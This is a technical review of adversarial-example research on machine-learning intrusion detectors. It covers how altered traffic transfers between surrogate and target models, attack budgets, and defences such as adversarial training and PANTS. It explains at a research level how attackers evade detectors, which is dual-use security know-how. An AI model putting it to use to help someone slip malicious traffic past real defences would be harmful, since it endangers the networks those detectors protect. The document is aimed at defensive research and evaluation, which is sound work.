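The average attack success rate was therefore about 56%. Alatawi gives the same figure when comparing undefended detectors with adversarially trained ones, but gives 41% in the abstract. Only the 56% figure is consistent with the detection rates. Excluding the surrogate, on which the examples were most effective, lowers the average only to about 54%.

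The same calculation works for each detector separately, using false-alarm rates derived from Alatawi's balanced accuracies. The results are approximate because the published figures have only two decimal places. They also depend on the assumption that the altered flows were a representative sample of the malicious ones.

| Detector | Unaltered attacks missed | Altered attacks missed | Newly missed, as a share of those caught before | False-alarm rate |
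|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate network | 8% | 82% | at least 81% | 2% |
| Random forest | 3% | 71% | at least 70% | 1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 3% | 52% | at least 50% | 1% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 2% | 25% | at least 24% | 6% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 9% | 32% | at least 26% | 1% |
| Logistic regression | 22% | 45% | at least 30% | 16% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 57% | 72% | at least 35% | 5% |
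| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 3% | 80% | at least 79% | 65% |

An uncorrected miss rate can be misleading because it includes attacks the detector would have missed anyway. Linear discriminant analysis, which separates the classes with a single weighted sum, missed altered attacks about as often as the random forest did. But it caught only 43% of unaltered attacks, and the alteration may have made a difference to just a third of those. The random forest caught 97% of unaltered attacks, then missed at least 70% of those once they were altered. For the random forest and most of the other tree models, ordinary misses explain very little of the miss rate on altered attacks.

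LightGBM looks like the most resistant detector, and Alatawi ranks it first among the undefended models. It also raised false alarms on about 6% of benign flows, compared with 1% for XGBoost, a similar kind of model. On the network with a million benign flows a day, that would be about 60,000 false alarms a day. Some of LightGBM's resistance may come from labelling more traffic malicious, though doing so doesn't always help. Quadratic discriminant analysis, which draws a curved boundary between the classes, labelled about 65% of benign flows malicious and still missed 80% of the altered attacks.

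The perceptron missed only 32% of altered attacks while keeping false alarms to about 1%. This is the most surprising result in the table because the perceptron, with a single hidden layer of 100 units, was the target closest in design to the surrogate. If similar models share weaknesses, it should have been among the easiest to mislead. Alatawi does not explain the result, but it shows at least that similarity of design is a poor guide to how well attacks will transfer, even when the training data are identical.

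### Do random forests resist or collapse?

Earlier results suggested that tree ensembles resist transferred attacks. Fewer than 4% of the examples that Zhang, Han and colleagues made using a perceptron evaded their boosted trees. But in Alatawi's study, tree models missed between 25% and 71% of altered attacks. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports an even worse result.

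In one study, researchers trained three detectors on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.2 million flows from internet-connected devices, covering benign traffic and eleven kinds of attack. They used FGSM and PGD to make adversarial examples on a neural network that they call convolutional, though it consists of six fully connected layers, and then tested the examples on a random forest. The forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% under the smallest FGSM alteration. Making the alteration ten times larger barely changed the result.

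The forest made almost no mistakes beforehand, so ordinary misses cannot be the cause. It probably ended up labelling nearly every flow benign. Benign flows made up 26.9% of the test set, so a detector that labelled every flow benign would score 26.9%.

But this is hardly a case of transfer. The same FGSM examples only lowered the accuracy of the network they were made on from 99.1% to 95.5%. So for at least two thirds of all the test flows, the alteration caused the forest to make an error while the network still classified the flow correctly. If the two models shared a weakness, we would expect the alteration to cause errors in the model it was designed for. The forest seems to have been so brittle that almost any small change would cause errors.

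The choice of columns could explain that brittleness. The 30 features included the flow's identifier, its source and destination ports, and a timestamp. Researchers usually run each attack in a dataset at a set time and from particular machines, so a forest can reach near-perfect accuracy by learning when and where the attacks took place. Raj and colleagues rescaled each column by its standard deviation, and their smallest alteration moved every column by up to 0.01 standard deviations. If the ports had a standard deviation of 20,000, that would be up to 200 port numbers, enough to change port 22, which SSH uses, to a different port. An attacker who made that change could not reach the service. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, the alteration would be up to about 14 minutes.

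Nobody has tested this explanation, which would require retraining the forest without those columns. Another possibility is that many flow statistics are exactly zero. A tree that checks whether such a value is above zero will change its answer after the slightest alteration, as one of the trees did in the experiments with digits. Adding random noise of the same size would help distinguish a shared weakness from brittleness. Raj and colleagues ran a noise test and rated the forest unsuitable for shifting data, which is consistent with brittleness, but they also rated it unsuitable for every other use they considered.

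Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi, in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, came to the opposite conclusion about forests. They trained a separate perceptron on CIC-IDS2017 as the surrogate and made FGSM and PGD examples that had to preserve some basic relationships between features. Their random forest stayed stable under every attack, while their target perceptron did much worse under transferred PGD. The two studies differ in their data, features and checks on the altered flows, so it's unclear which difference protected the second forest. Still, the result makes Raj and colleagues' general advice to deploy neural networks instead of forests hard to accept.

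### When the training data differ

In most of these experiments, the surrogate and the target learned from the same dataset, but a real attacker would seldom have the defender's traffic to train on. In *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks*, Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effect of a different model from that of different data. They built two convolutional networks, with nine and fifteen convolutional layers, and trained each on three datasets: botnet traffic from nine internet-connected devices, domain names generated by malware, and internet measurement records. They ran five attacks, some at several strengths.

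When only the model changed, transfer was erratic. Of 35 combinations in which the attack worked on the source, 24 had a success rate below 5% on the target and six were above 50%. On the botnet data, one setting of JSMA transferred every time from the shallower network to the deeper one but never in the other direction. A weaker setting transferred from the deeper network to the shallower one 99.6% of the time. No attack tried on the measurement data transferred more than 1.4% of the time.

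When only the data changed, the success rate never rose above 20%, and when both changed it never rose above 4%. These low rates offer only limited reassurance to a defender whose traffic is private, because the datasets involve different tasks. There is no particular reason why an alteration that hides botnet traffic should affect a model that classifies domain names. Detectors on two company networks would have more in common, since both would be built to recognise similar attacks from similar measurements.

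Nowroozi and colleagues also replaced the target with an LSTM in two of the cases where transfer had worked. The success rate fell from 99.6% to 23.6% in one case and from 63% to 0.1% in the other. But between 29% and 47% of the other models' examples got past the LSTM hybrid in Zhang and colleagues' table. Nowroozi and colleagues' two selected cases are not enough to show that LSTMs are especially resistant to transferred attacks.

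Nowroozi, Ghelichkhani and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison in a follow-up, *Unscrambling the Rectification of Adversarial Attacks Transferability across Computer Networks*. They used the same tools to process the packets of two intrusion datasets, one from the CIC family and one from UNSW. They also pushed each example further past the surrogate's decision boundary than standard attack software does. Attacks built on a nine-layer surrogate had a success rate between 53% and 100% against a three-layer network trained on the other dataset.

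Larger alterations alone can't explain the jump from almost nothing in 2021. For one common attack, the average change was about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with 5 to 22 in the earlier study. The closer match between the two tasks probably contributed. Another cause is that the published procedure checks the target model's output while it builds each example. These figures therefore show what is possible with feedback from the target, and probably overstate what an outsider could achieve against a real network without it.

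In a more recent study, Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi tested their detectors on one day of traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and found that adversarial examples transferred only to a limited extent. The two datasets come from the same institute and have features computed by the same program, which should have favoured the attacker. However, detectors often do badly on traffic from a network they were not trained on, so it would be important to know how many of the unaltered attacks each one still caught.

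These results suggest that attacks transfer less easily between models trained on different data, but they don't show how much less. The only high transfer rates across datasets come from a procedure that queries the target model, and the lowest come from unrelated tasks.

### How large a change counts as small

Studies differ so much in how far they let an attack change the input that their success rates are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues limited each change to 20% of the feature's original value. Raj and colleagues let every feature change by a fixed fraction of its standard deviation. Alatawi scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 but states no limit on the changes.

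Suppose a malicious flow lasts 0.1 seconds and the longest flow in the dataset lasts 120 seconds. A limit of 20% of the original value allows the duration to change by 0.02 seconds. A budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 allows a change of 1.2 seconds, 60 times as much, even though it sounds much stricter. The same will happen with many other features, because most flows are short and a few are very long. A change that looks tiny after scaling can therefore turn a typical flow into a very different one.

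This may be a large part of why Alatawi's best attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time, while only roughly 7% to 14% of flows got through in blind transfer between Zhang and colleagues' detectors, in the two directions worked out above. The attacks, datasets and detectors also differed, and their effects can't be separated without a stated budget. The lower figures are probably closer to what an outsider could achieve with flows that must still work as attacks, since they come from the study with the tightest limits on what an attacker may change.

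## What do cross-model attacks imply for defence?

Researchers often treat transfer as a reason to build detectors that withstand altered traffic whichever model the attacker used to work out the alteration. The argument has four premises:

1. An outsider who has similar traffic can train a surrogate.
2. Some of the adversarial examples that mislead the surrogate also mislead the target.
3. Keeping the target's parameters secret, or changing its architecture, stops only the examples that do not transfer.
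4. A defence that merely makes the target's own gradients useless to an attacker does nothing about examples made on other models.

The target therefore has to cope with the altered flows themselves, wherever they came from. This conclusion also assumes that enough examples transfer to matter, and most of the objections below concern that assumption.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of why changing the architecture may not help. A network provider discovers that attackers are evading its LSTM hybrid, which classifies attacks by type, and replaces it with a perceptron. Based on the transfer rate between those two models, most of the old adversarial flows would also evade the perceptron.

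Goodfellow pointed out in 2018 that some defences deny the attacker a useful gradient without making the decision boundary more secure. An attacker can still evade the defended model with examples made on another model whose gradients are intact.

An inequality shows why the conclusion does not depend on the attacker's architecture. Let $\delta_A$ be an alteration worked out on a surrogate with architecture $A$, and let $S$ be the set of allowed alterations. Then

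$$L(\theta, x+\delta_A, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The left side is the target's loss under the transferred attack, and the right side is the highest loss that any allowed attack could cause, even with full knowledge of the target. If no allowed alteration to a flow can change the target's label for it, an attack built on a surrogate can't change that label either. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024) uses a similar inequality for attacks on the training of wireless receivers, and concludes that the success of a transferred attack depends partly on the target's vulnerability.

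The maximum is usually too hard to compute for a neural network, so researchers estimate it by attacking the model directly. A weak attack gives too low an estimate. If a transferred attack does more damage than a direct one with the same budget, the direct attack has missed the worst case, possibly because the defence hides gradients.

### Evidence from another kind of security classifier

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) measured transfer on a much larger scale than the intrusion studies above. Deepfake detectors decide whether a picture of a face is genuine or manipulated, so, like intrusion detectors, they have two labels and an attacker who wants one of them. The researchers trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They used two attacks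 to alter 2,000 manipulated images against each detector in turn, then tested the altered images on all the others. They counted only images that the target detector had caught before alteration, which excludes the ordinary misses that complicate the intrusion results.

Manipulated images made using the other detectors evaded the target an average of 7.2% of the time with one attack and 19.5% with the other. The researchers then let the attacker use the best source detector and attack for each image, but excluded any source that shared the target's network design or had trained on all of its manipulated images. This raised the success rate to 64.5%.

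That figure is an upper limit. For most targets, it means that at least one of 60 altered versions of an image (from 30 permitted sources and two attacks) got through, and an outsider would not know in advance which one. Sending all 60 would probably set off many alarms. Even so, with their design and part of their training data hidden, these detectors were still far more exposed than the averages suggest.

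### Two meanings of "robust across architectures"

A "cross-model defence" can mean a single defended model that resists attacks made on any architecture, or a defence procedure, such as a training method, that works on whatever architecture it is applied to. Test results could be laid out in a table with a row for each architecture a defender might protect and a column for each one an attacker might use as a surrogate. A defender who runs a single detector needs good results across its row, while a procedure that works on any architecture needs them in every row.

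Transfer is a direct reason to want a defended network to withstand attacks built on any surrogate model, because the defender can't choose which surrogate the attacker uses. It is a much weaker reason to want the same defence to work for other types of network. A procedure that protected only convolutional networks would be enough by this argument, provided it protected them against attacks built on any model.

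A general procedure would still be useful because designers replace their models, and many prefer tree ensembles, which lack the gradients that some kinds of adversarial training need. The earlier explanations of transfer suggest that such a procedure may be possible. If detectors share weaknesses because they rely on the same fragile columns, removing those columns should help several architectures at once. But anyone who claims that a procedure is general has to show that it works on each kind of model.

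Zhang and colleagues retrained their three benign-or-malicious detectors on the same collection of adversarial examples and then attacked each one directly. Most attacks became less successful. However, the success rate of one attack, which estimates gradients from queries, fell from 27.7% to 19.4% against the perceptron but rose from 6.3% to 18.8% against the LSTM hybrid.

### Is an unusual model protection enough?

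If transfer is partial and one-sided, a defender might do well simply by picking a model that attackers are unlikely to copy. Nowroozi and colleagues recommend this defence. They found that two of the attacks that had transferred were much less effective against an LSTM, and concluded that a mismatch in architecture is enough to prevent transfer. The LSTM also needs no special training. Goodfellow likewise held that a secure model should, among other things, be less vulnerable to attacks transferred from related models.

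Diversity has some value, but calling it "sufficient" is too strong. Nowroozi and colleagues called an attack transferable only if it succeeded more than half the time, so an attack that got 41% of malware-generated domain names past the target counted as a failure. They also never tried adversarial examples made on an LSTM, although attackers can train their own once they suspect that a defender uses one.

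An attacker can also prepare one example against several surrogates at once. Goodfellow describes a 2016 experiment by Liu and colleagues with five image networks, in which each altered image had to mislead four of them. The network left out classified between 0% and 6% of the images correctly. Three of the five were versions of one design with different numbers of layers, so leaving out one of those was a weak test. But the other two, whose designs were not close to any of the others, classified only 5% and 6% correctly. The result probably overstates the danger to an intrusion detector, because these image classifiers had many possible wrong labels and traffic flows can be altered much less than images.

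How much a mismatch helps may also depend on the attack. In Mamede and colleagues' experiment, sharing the exact network design raised the success rate of one attack by about 22 percentage points. For the other attack, shared pretraining and shared training data mattered most, so a defender who changed only the design would have gained less.

How much a low transfer rate protects a network depends partly on what the attacker needs. If 7% of altered flows get through independently of one another, an attacker who needs only one success has about a 52% chance within ten attempts. A flood needs many flows to get through, so it mostly fails if it loses 93% of them. In practice, successes are not independent, because some kinds of traffic evade a given detector nearly every time and others never do. A defender who does not know which kinds evade the detector therefore cannot rely much on the average.

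### Can an outsider build a good enough surrogate?

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS*, think that published experiments make transfer look too easy. Companies train detectors on private traffic and may compute their own features, while researchers often train the surrogate and the target on the same public dataset. Their proposed score for the feasibility of an attack combines three similarities between surrogate and target:

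$$\text{TFS} = \alpha\, f_{\text{align}} + \beta\, A_{\text{sim}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{hom}}.$$

Here $f_{\text{align}}$ is the number of features the two models share divided by the number that either uses, $A_{\text{sim}}$ is the similarity of their architectures, $D_{\text{hom}}$ is the similarity of their data, and the Greek letters are weights. They report that the score correlates strongly with actual success rates, and they advise designers to vary features and architectures.

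This is probably the best objection to the argument. The lowest transfer rates in the previous section came from experiments where the training data differed, although the tasks differed too. But the same paper lists reasons for attackers to persist: they can use public datasets and existing models in place of the target's, and do all the preparation offline.

Shared columns may also be a poor measure of how well two detectors match. An attacker on a real network alters packets, and the target then computes its own features from them. Suppose the surrogate uses the average gap between packets and the target uses packets per second. They share no columns, so $f_{\text{align}}$ is zero, yet slowing the traffic changes both features. Keeping feature definitions private will make the attacker's work less precise, but it can't remove the relationship between measurements of the same traffic.

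A company that trains its own detector on its own traffic can reasonably expect fewer attacks to transfer to it than the published rates suggest. A vendor that sells the same trained detector to many customers can be less confident of this, because an attacker may be able to buy a copy.

### Other attacks and changed traffic

A detector that resists examples from every architecture may still fail against a different attack method. After Alatawi trained detectors on adversarial examples, PGD succeeded 5% of the time on average and FGSM 3%, but the query-based attack ZOO succeeded 44% of the time. All three sets of examples came from the same surrogate, so the source architecture can't explain the difference. In an older case from image recognition, Goodfellow describes a digit classifier that researchers by 2018 regarded as highly robust to attacks that limited the change to each pixel, but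 an attack that measured the total change instead could still break it.

Changes in network traffic are a separate problem. Mamede and colleagues describe earlier work by Serrano and colleagues on deepfake detectors, in which adversarial training became less reliable when the datasets differed.

All of this is correct, and the inequality above has the same limits. It covers only alterations in $S$, and a defender who has tested it on last year's flows knows little about whether it will hold for next year's. A claim of robustness should therefore name the attacks, the budget and the traffic, as well as the source architectures that the argument from transfer requires.

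### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Goodfellow suggested choosing between a defended and an undefended model by asking how often attacks will come. If a defence costs $c$ points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains $g$ points on adversarial ones, and all errors are equally bad, it pays off only when the adversarial share of inputs exceeds

$$p = \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

A defence breaks even when the accuracy it gains on adversarial inputs offsets the accuracy it loses on clean ones. For one defended image classifier in 2018, this happened when about 7.1% of inputs were adversarial. A detector that loses one percentage point on clean inputs and gains 40 on adversarial ones would break even at 2.4%. On the network with a million benign flows and 100 malicious ones a day, adversarial flows can't exceed about 0.01% of the total, which is far below both break-even points.

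Some errors are worse than others in intrusion detection. Suppose a network carries a million benign flows and 100 malicious ones, all disguised by attackers. A defence catches 40 more of the malicious flows but raises the false-alarm rate by one percentage point, which adds 250 false alarms for each extra detection. At five minutes per alarm, that is about 21 hours of staff time, which might be worthwhile to catch an intruder in a hospital's records but not a routine port scan. If attackers disguise only one malicious flow in ten and the defence catches the same share of those, each extra detection takes ten times as much staff time.

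Defenders may do better to put the time needed to make a detector robust into other controls. A login server that locks an account after several wrong passwords limits password guessing, however normal the traffic looks. The detector matters more for devices that defenders can't patch or configure, such as many cheap cameras, because they have fewer other options there. Defenders who do pay for robustness can use the argument from transfer to decide what to ask for, but it doesn't settle how much to spend.

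### Testing with architectures the defence has never seen

The natural test is to attack the defended detector with examples made on architectures that played no part in producing training examples, tuning the defence or setting its thresholds. Few published results on intrusion detectors meet this condition. Alatawi's training and test examples all came from one neural network, and Alatawi states that the results are not a universal guarantee. Zhang and colleagues made their training examples on the same three architectures they then defended.

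The choice of source models matters a great deal, and a network with a few extra layers is barely a new architecture. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue that mapping the risk completely is impractical. They propose testing with surrogates whose internal representations are similar to the target's and others whose representations are dissimilar. Mamede and colleagues' results suggest reporting the most successful source model as well as the average, and holding out training data as well as architecture.

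Testers should also use defended models as surrogates, because it is unclear whether they make better ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that they do. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no clear relationship between a surrogate's robustness and how well its examples transferred, but it used only ten models and its correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, so it could easily have missed one. Testers also should not choose an attack only by how well it works against their own surrogate, because *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) reports that in malware detection, stronger white-box attacks tended to transfer less well.

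The test also needs an undefended detector as a control. If a held-out attack gets 4% of flows past the undefended detector and 3% past the defended one, the attack was too weak to reveal much about the defence. Both versions should be tested on the same examples at the same false-alarm rate, and the count should include only malicious flows that each version catches unaltered. Zhang and colleagues' three detectors would be enough for a first attempt. Researchers could build the defence with examples from two of them, attack it with examples from the third, and repeat until each detector has been left out.

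## Does training on adversarial examples make a detector robust?

In adversarial training, a model learns from altered inputs with their correct labels, so a disguised malicious flow is still labelled malicious. *Defense That Attacks* calls it the most reliable defence in image recognition, where adaptive attacks broke many earlier defences that worked by hiding gradients. It usually helps intrusion detectors too, but how much depends on which altered flows the model trains on and whether those flows change as the model changes.

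### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues proposed in 2017 to minimise the average loss after an attacker has altered every input in the worst allowed way:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

$D$ is the distribution of labelled traffic and $S$ is the set of allowed alterations. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum. One training step goes as follows:

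1. Take a batch of labelled flows, for example 64 of them.
2. Run PGD on each flow against the model as it currently stands.
3. Compute the loss on the altered flows, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to $\theta$, and move $\theta$ a little in the direction that lowers it.
5. Take the next batch and attack the updated model.

The last step matters most because it updates the attack as the model changes. Many intrusion studies use "adversarial training" to mean a simpler procedure of attacking a finished detector once, adding the resulting examples to the training data and retraining. This trains the new model only against alterations that worked on the old one.

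The surrogate from the earlier linear example, with weights (2, 1, 0), shows the difference. Suppose a malicious flow has the value 0.3 in all three columns, which gives a score of 0.9. An attack with a budget of 0.4 lowers the first two columns to −0.1, so the score falls to −0.3 and the detector misses the flow. Now suppose retraining on that example changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5, 2). The old example now scores 0.5, and the detector catches it. But an attacker who targets the retrained detector will lower all three columns, and the score again falls from 0.9 to −0.3. The worst-case drop is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3 in both cases. Min-max training would have tended to reduce that sum.

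### Training on other models' examples

Adversarial training can fail if the attack is too weak, even when the attack is updated along with the model. A single FGSM step relies on the gradient at the original input. The model can lower its training loss by changing that gradient so that the step no longer causes a misclassification, without moving its decision boundary away from the flow. Examples transferred from another model then still evade the detector, as they do with other defences that hide gradients, an effect called gradient masking. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reported that adversarial training helped against white-box attacks but did not protect effectively against black-box ones, and *Defense-GAN* (2018) attributed the gap to gradient masking.

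In response, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues devised ensemble adversarial training, in a paper of that name presented in 2018. Some of the adversarial training examples come from other models, which the researchers train beforehand and then leave fixed. The model in training cannot change those models' gradients, so it can reduce its loss on their examples only by classifying them correctly. The method also prepares the model for the attack a defender should most expect from an outsider, who crafts examples on a surrogate model.

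Solving the inner maximum exactly would make the other models unnecessary, because the solution would already cover transferred alterations. PGD only approximates that solution, so examples from other models can still add alterations that PGD misses. But the fixed models used in ensemble training supply only particular alterations, and an attacker may find others.

### Giving up some accuracy

Making a detector robust can lower its accuracy on ordinary traffic, and sometimes no detector can avoid this loss. Suppose each flow has two features. Timing is always 0.1 for malicious flows and −0.1 for benign ones. Volume is 1 for malicious flows and −1 for benign ones, except that 5% of flows have the other class's value. A detector that uses only timing is perfect on ordinary traffic, but an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.4 can flip the sign of timing and fool it. A detector that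 uses only volume is 95% accurate with or without the attack, because the attacker can only lower 1 to 0.6, which is still positive.

Combining the columns doesn't solve this problem. An unusual benign flow has timing −0.1 and volume 1. An attacker can give an ordinary malicious flow the same values by changing its timing by 0.2, so any detector has to mislabel one of the two. If attacks are rare, the defender may well prefer to label the benign flow correctly.

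TRADES, a training method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (a third Zhang) published in 2019 in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, makes that choice explicit. For a neural network it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the set of probabilities that the model gives the labels, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term rewards accuracy on unaltered traffic. The second penalises any prediction that an allowed alteration can shift, whether or not the prediction was correct. The designer sets $\beta$, the weight of the second term.

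Suppose one detector gives a malicious flow a 90% probability of being malicious, and the worst alteration reduces this to 60%. Another gives the same flow 80%, which falls only to 75%. Their losses are $0.105 + 0.226\beta$ and $0.223 + 0.007\beta$. The second detector has the lower loss only when $\beta$ is above about 0.54.

Most published methods for intrusion detectors set the balance more crudely, by averaging the loss on ordinary and altered flows or by adding altered flows to the training data. TRADES and the min-max objective also treat benign and malicious flows alike, though evasion starts only from malicious traffic. A designer could restrict the inner attack to malicious flows to avoid using model capacity on alterations nobody is likely to make. But that would also push the decision boundary towards benign traffic and tend to raise the false-alarm rate.

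### What ensemble training did for three detectors

Zhang and colleagues applied a version of ensemble adversarial training to their three detectors: a perceptron, a convolutional network and an LSTM hybrid. They took 250,000 malicious flows and used FGSM and two iterative variants of it to attack the trained detectors, in both their benign-or-malicious and attack-type versions. This produced about 3.45 million successful adversarial examples, more than the roughly 2.2 million genuine malicious flows in the training data. They then retrained every model on the original data and these examples combined. The examples were therefore a fixed batch, generated from earlier copies of the models being defended.

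The training attacks changed each feature by at most 20% but did not follow the other restrictions, so some of the examples may not correspond to any valid flow. The later tests reran the five query-based attacks from the earlier experiments, which were limited to 22 features, against the retrained models. This test is fairer than many because the attacks differed from those used in training and could adjust to the retrained models.

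In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the average attack success rate fell by 6.70 percentage points to about 13.5% for attack-type detection, and by 5.78 points to about 17.1% for benign-or-malicious detection. Zhang and colleagues write that the rate drops to 6.70% and 5.78%, but their charts plot both the remaining success rate and the reduction for every attack and model, and these figures match the average reductions. A later result in the same paper confirms this. Another defence, which looks for repeated queries, cut success in benign-or-malicious detection by a further 12.38 points, which would be impossible if the rate were already 5.78%.

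Those averages include a fourth model that combines the votes of the other three. The table shows how the three individual models performed at benign-or-malicious detection. The figures for old examples are the attack's original success rate against each model multiplied by the share of that model's old adversarial examples that still passed after retraining. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

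| Detector | Success before | Old examples, after retraining | Fresh attacks, after retraining | False-alarm rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 33.8% | 13.5% | 22.9% | 0.6%, 0.6% |
| Convolutional network | 19.8% | 10.5% | 13.8% | 0.6%, 0.8% |
| LSTM hybrid | 27.2% | 13.2% | 19.9% | 0.6%, 0.9% |

Retraining therefore removed around 30% of the attacker's successes, which is useful but far from a solution. Across both kinds of detection, between 38% and 53% of the old examples still got past the retrained single models unaltered. An attacker who made new examples did considerably better than one who reused the old ones. The linear example suggests this weakness in training on a fixed batch, and a study that tested only the old examples would have greatly overstated the benefit of retraining.

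Some of the remaining successful attacks have little to do with adversarial examples. With the query defence in place, four of the five attacks still succeeded about 6% of the time, and most of those successes took a single query, which means that the detector already mislabelled the flow without any alteration. These flows were mainly infiltration traffic. Zhang and colleagues had removed three columns that they thought the alterations might affect, and one of them, the total time between backward packets, was essential for recognising infiltration. Restoring it raised the detection rate for infiltration above 97%. Removing columns that an attacker can influence is another way to trade accuracy for robustness, and here it greatly reduced accuracy on infiltration traffic.

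Retraining raised one attack's success rate against the LSTM hybrid from 6.3% to 18.8%, but it may not have made the model weaker. Before retraining, three of the other attacks succeeded about 35% of the time, so the 6.3% rate was probably due to a failure of that attack's gradient estimates rather than real resistance. After retraining, all five attacks succeeded between 18% and 21% of the time. The strongest attack matters most to a defender, and its success rate fell from 35.7% to 20.7%.

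Accuracy on ordinary traffic hardly changed with retraining, going from 98.7% for all three models to between 98.5% and 98.7%. But on the network with a million benign flows a day, the retrained LSTM hybrid would raise nearly 3,000 more false alarms a day and the convolutional network about 1,800 more. The perceptron would raise no more. Zhang and colleagues observe that the retrained models tend to label ambiguous flows malicious, as we would expect when every altered flow in training carries that label.

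After retraining, the detectors that classify traffic by attack type were much better at recognising some rare attacks, even unaltered ones. The perceptron had labelled 14 of the 24 SQL injection flows in the test set benign, and after retraining it labelled only one benign. Part of this improvement may come from having more examples of rare traffic, because the original training data held 63 SQL injection flows and the adversarial attacks turned them into 1,083 varied copies. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training on CIC-IDS2017, all three detectors raised fewer false alarms than before, so adversarial training does not always increase false alarms as it did on the first dataset.

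### Training on traffic that real packets could produce

Most adversarial training edits flow records, and many of the edited records describe traffic that cannot exist. In *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (USENIX Security 2025), Jin and Apostolaki found that ordinary adversarial training with PGD reduced vulnerability but also accuracy. They think impossible flows explain much of the lost accuracy, because a model trained on them has to fit them too and may fit real flows less well as a result. They report that training on such flows lowered accuracy without improving robustness much.

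PANTS combines a standard attack with an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of equations and logical conditions or proves that none exist. The attack first proposes a new feature row. PANTS ranks the proposed features by how much they help mislead the model, then passes them to the solver one at a time, most important first. The solver looks for a sequence of packets that has those features and obeys the rules of the network and the limits on the attacker. If none exists, PANTS drops the latest feature and tries the next. Finally, it recomputes the features from the packets and checks whether the classifier mislabels them.

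In Jin and Apostolaki's worked example, the attacker can delay or pad only the packets it sends, no packet can exceed 1,500 bytes, and the total added delay can't exceed 20% of the flow's duration. Suppose the three packets in such a flow have gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. The limit allows 0.12 seconds of extra delay, so the average gap can rise from 0.20 to at most 0.24 seconds. A feature-space attack might set the average to 0.30 seconds and leave the duration unchanged. The solver would reject that row, so the model would never train on it.

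PANTS trains the model in repeated rounds on the sequences that pass, so the examples reflect changes in the model better than a fixed batch does. It can also generate examples for random forests, because the attack that proposes the features doesn't have to use a gradient.

Jin and Apostolaki tested several kinds of model on three network classification tasks. Their tool, PANTS, found adversarial examples that worked for a median of 35.3% of flows, 70% more often than one earlier tool and twice as often as another. In one task, an attacker who controlled the communicating machines could mislead a perceptron 81% of the time, a convolutional network 94% of the time and a transformer 99.8% of the time. Training with PANTS improved robustness by 52.7% without reducing accuracy. It also made the models more robust to attackers with abilities that the training had not assumed.

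The 52.7% reduction is the most encouraging result for adversarial training on network traffic. Even so, Jin and Apostolaki put the vulnerability of research classifiers to their examples at 70.33%, and if training removes 52.7% of that, about a third of attempts still succeed.

Adding more data does not explain the gain. Training the same models on ordinary synthetic traffic from a generator called NetShare was 92% to 99% less effective than PANTS for the random forest, the convolutional network and the transformer, and did not make the perceptron more robust.

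The experiments are less conclusive about how much harm unrealistic examples do. Zhang and colleagues also trained on flows that need not be valid, but lost very little accuracy. Their method differed in two ways from the PGD training that Jin and Apostolaki criticise. It added the altered flows to the original data instead of replacing the original flows, and it kept every change within 20%. Either difference could explain the better result. Even if unrealistic examples do little harm, realistic ones have the advantage of producing robustness to attacks someone could carry out.

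The examples are only as realistic as the rules the designer gives the solver. A cap on delay is a reasonable rule for an internet call, which becomes unusable if packets arrive late. Specifying what a botnet or an intruder needs to succeed is harder. Rules that are too loose still let harmless traffic labelled malicious into the training data, and rules that are too tight leave out some attacks that would work.

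### Two methods from 2026

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (May 2026), Nasir, Javed and colleagues try to strengthen the layers of a network that an attack disturbs most. They measure how much altering a flow changes each hidden layer's output, relative to the layer's normal output, and add this vulnerability score to the loss with a learned weight for each layer. They also attach a small classifier to each hidden layer, and add loss terms that keep the last layer's output and the input gradients similar for a flow and its altered version. They use PGD to generate the altered flows for training, increasing its budget from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations over 20 passes through the data.

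The detector is a small perceptron for UNSW-NB15. Nasir and colleagues compared it with an undefended network and with an existing adversarially trained one.

| Accuracy on | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Layer-wise method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered flows | 94.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| FGSM, budget 0.3 | 12.5% | 27.0% | 31.5% |
| PGD, budget 0.3 | 8.9% | 28.7% | 33.2% |
| Transferred examples | 15.3% | 38.3% | 42.5% |

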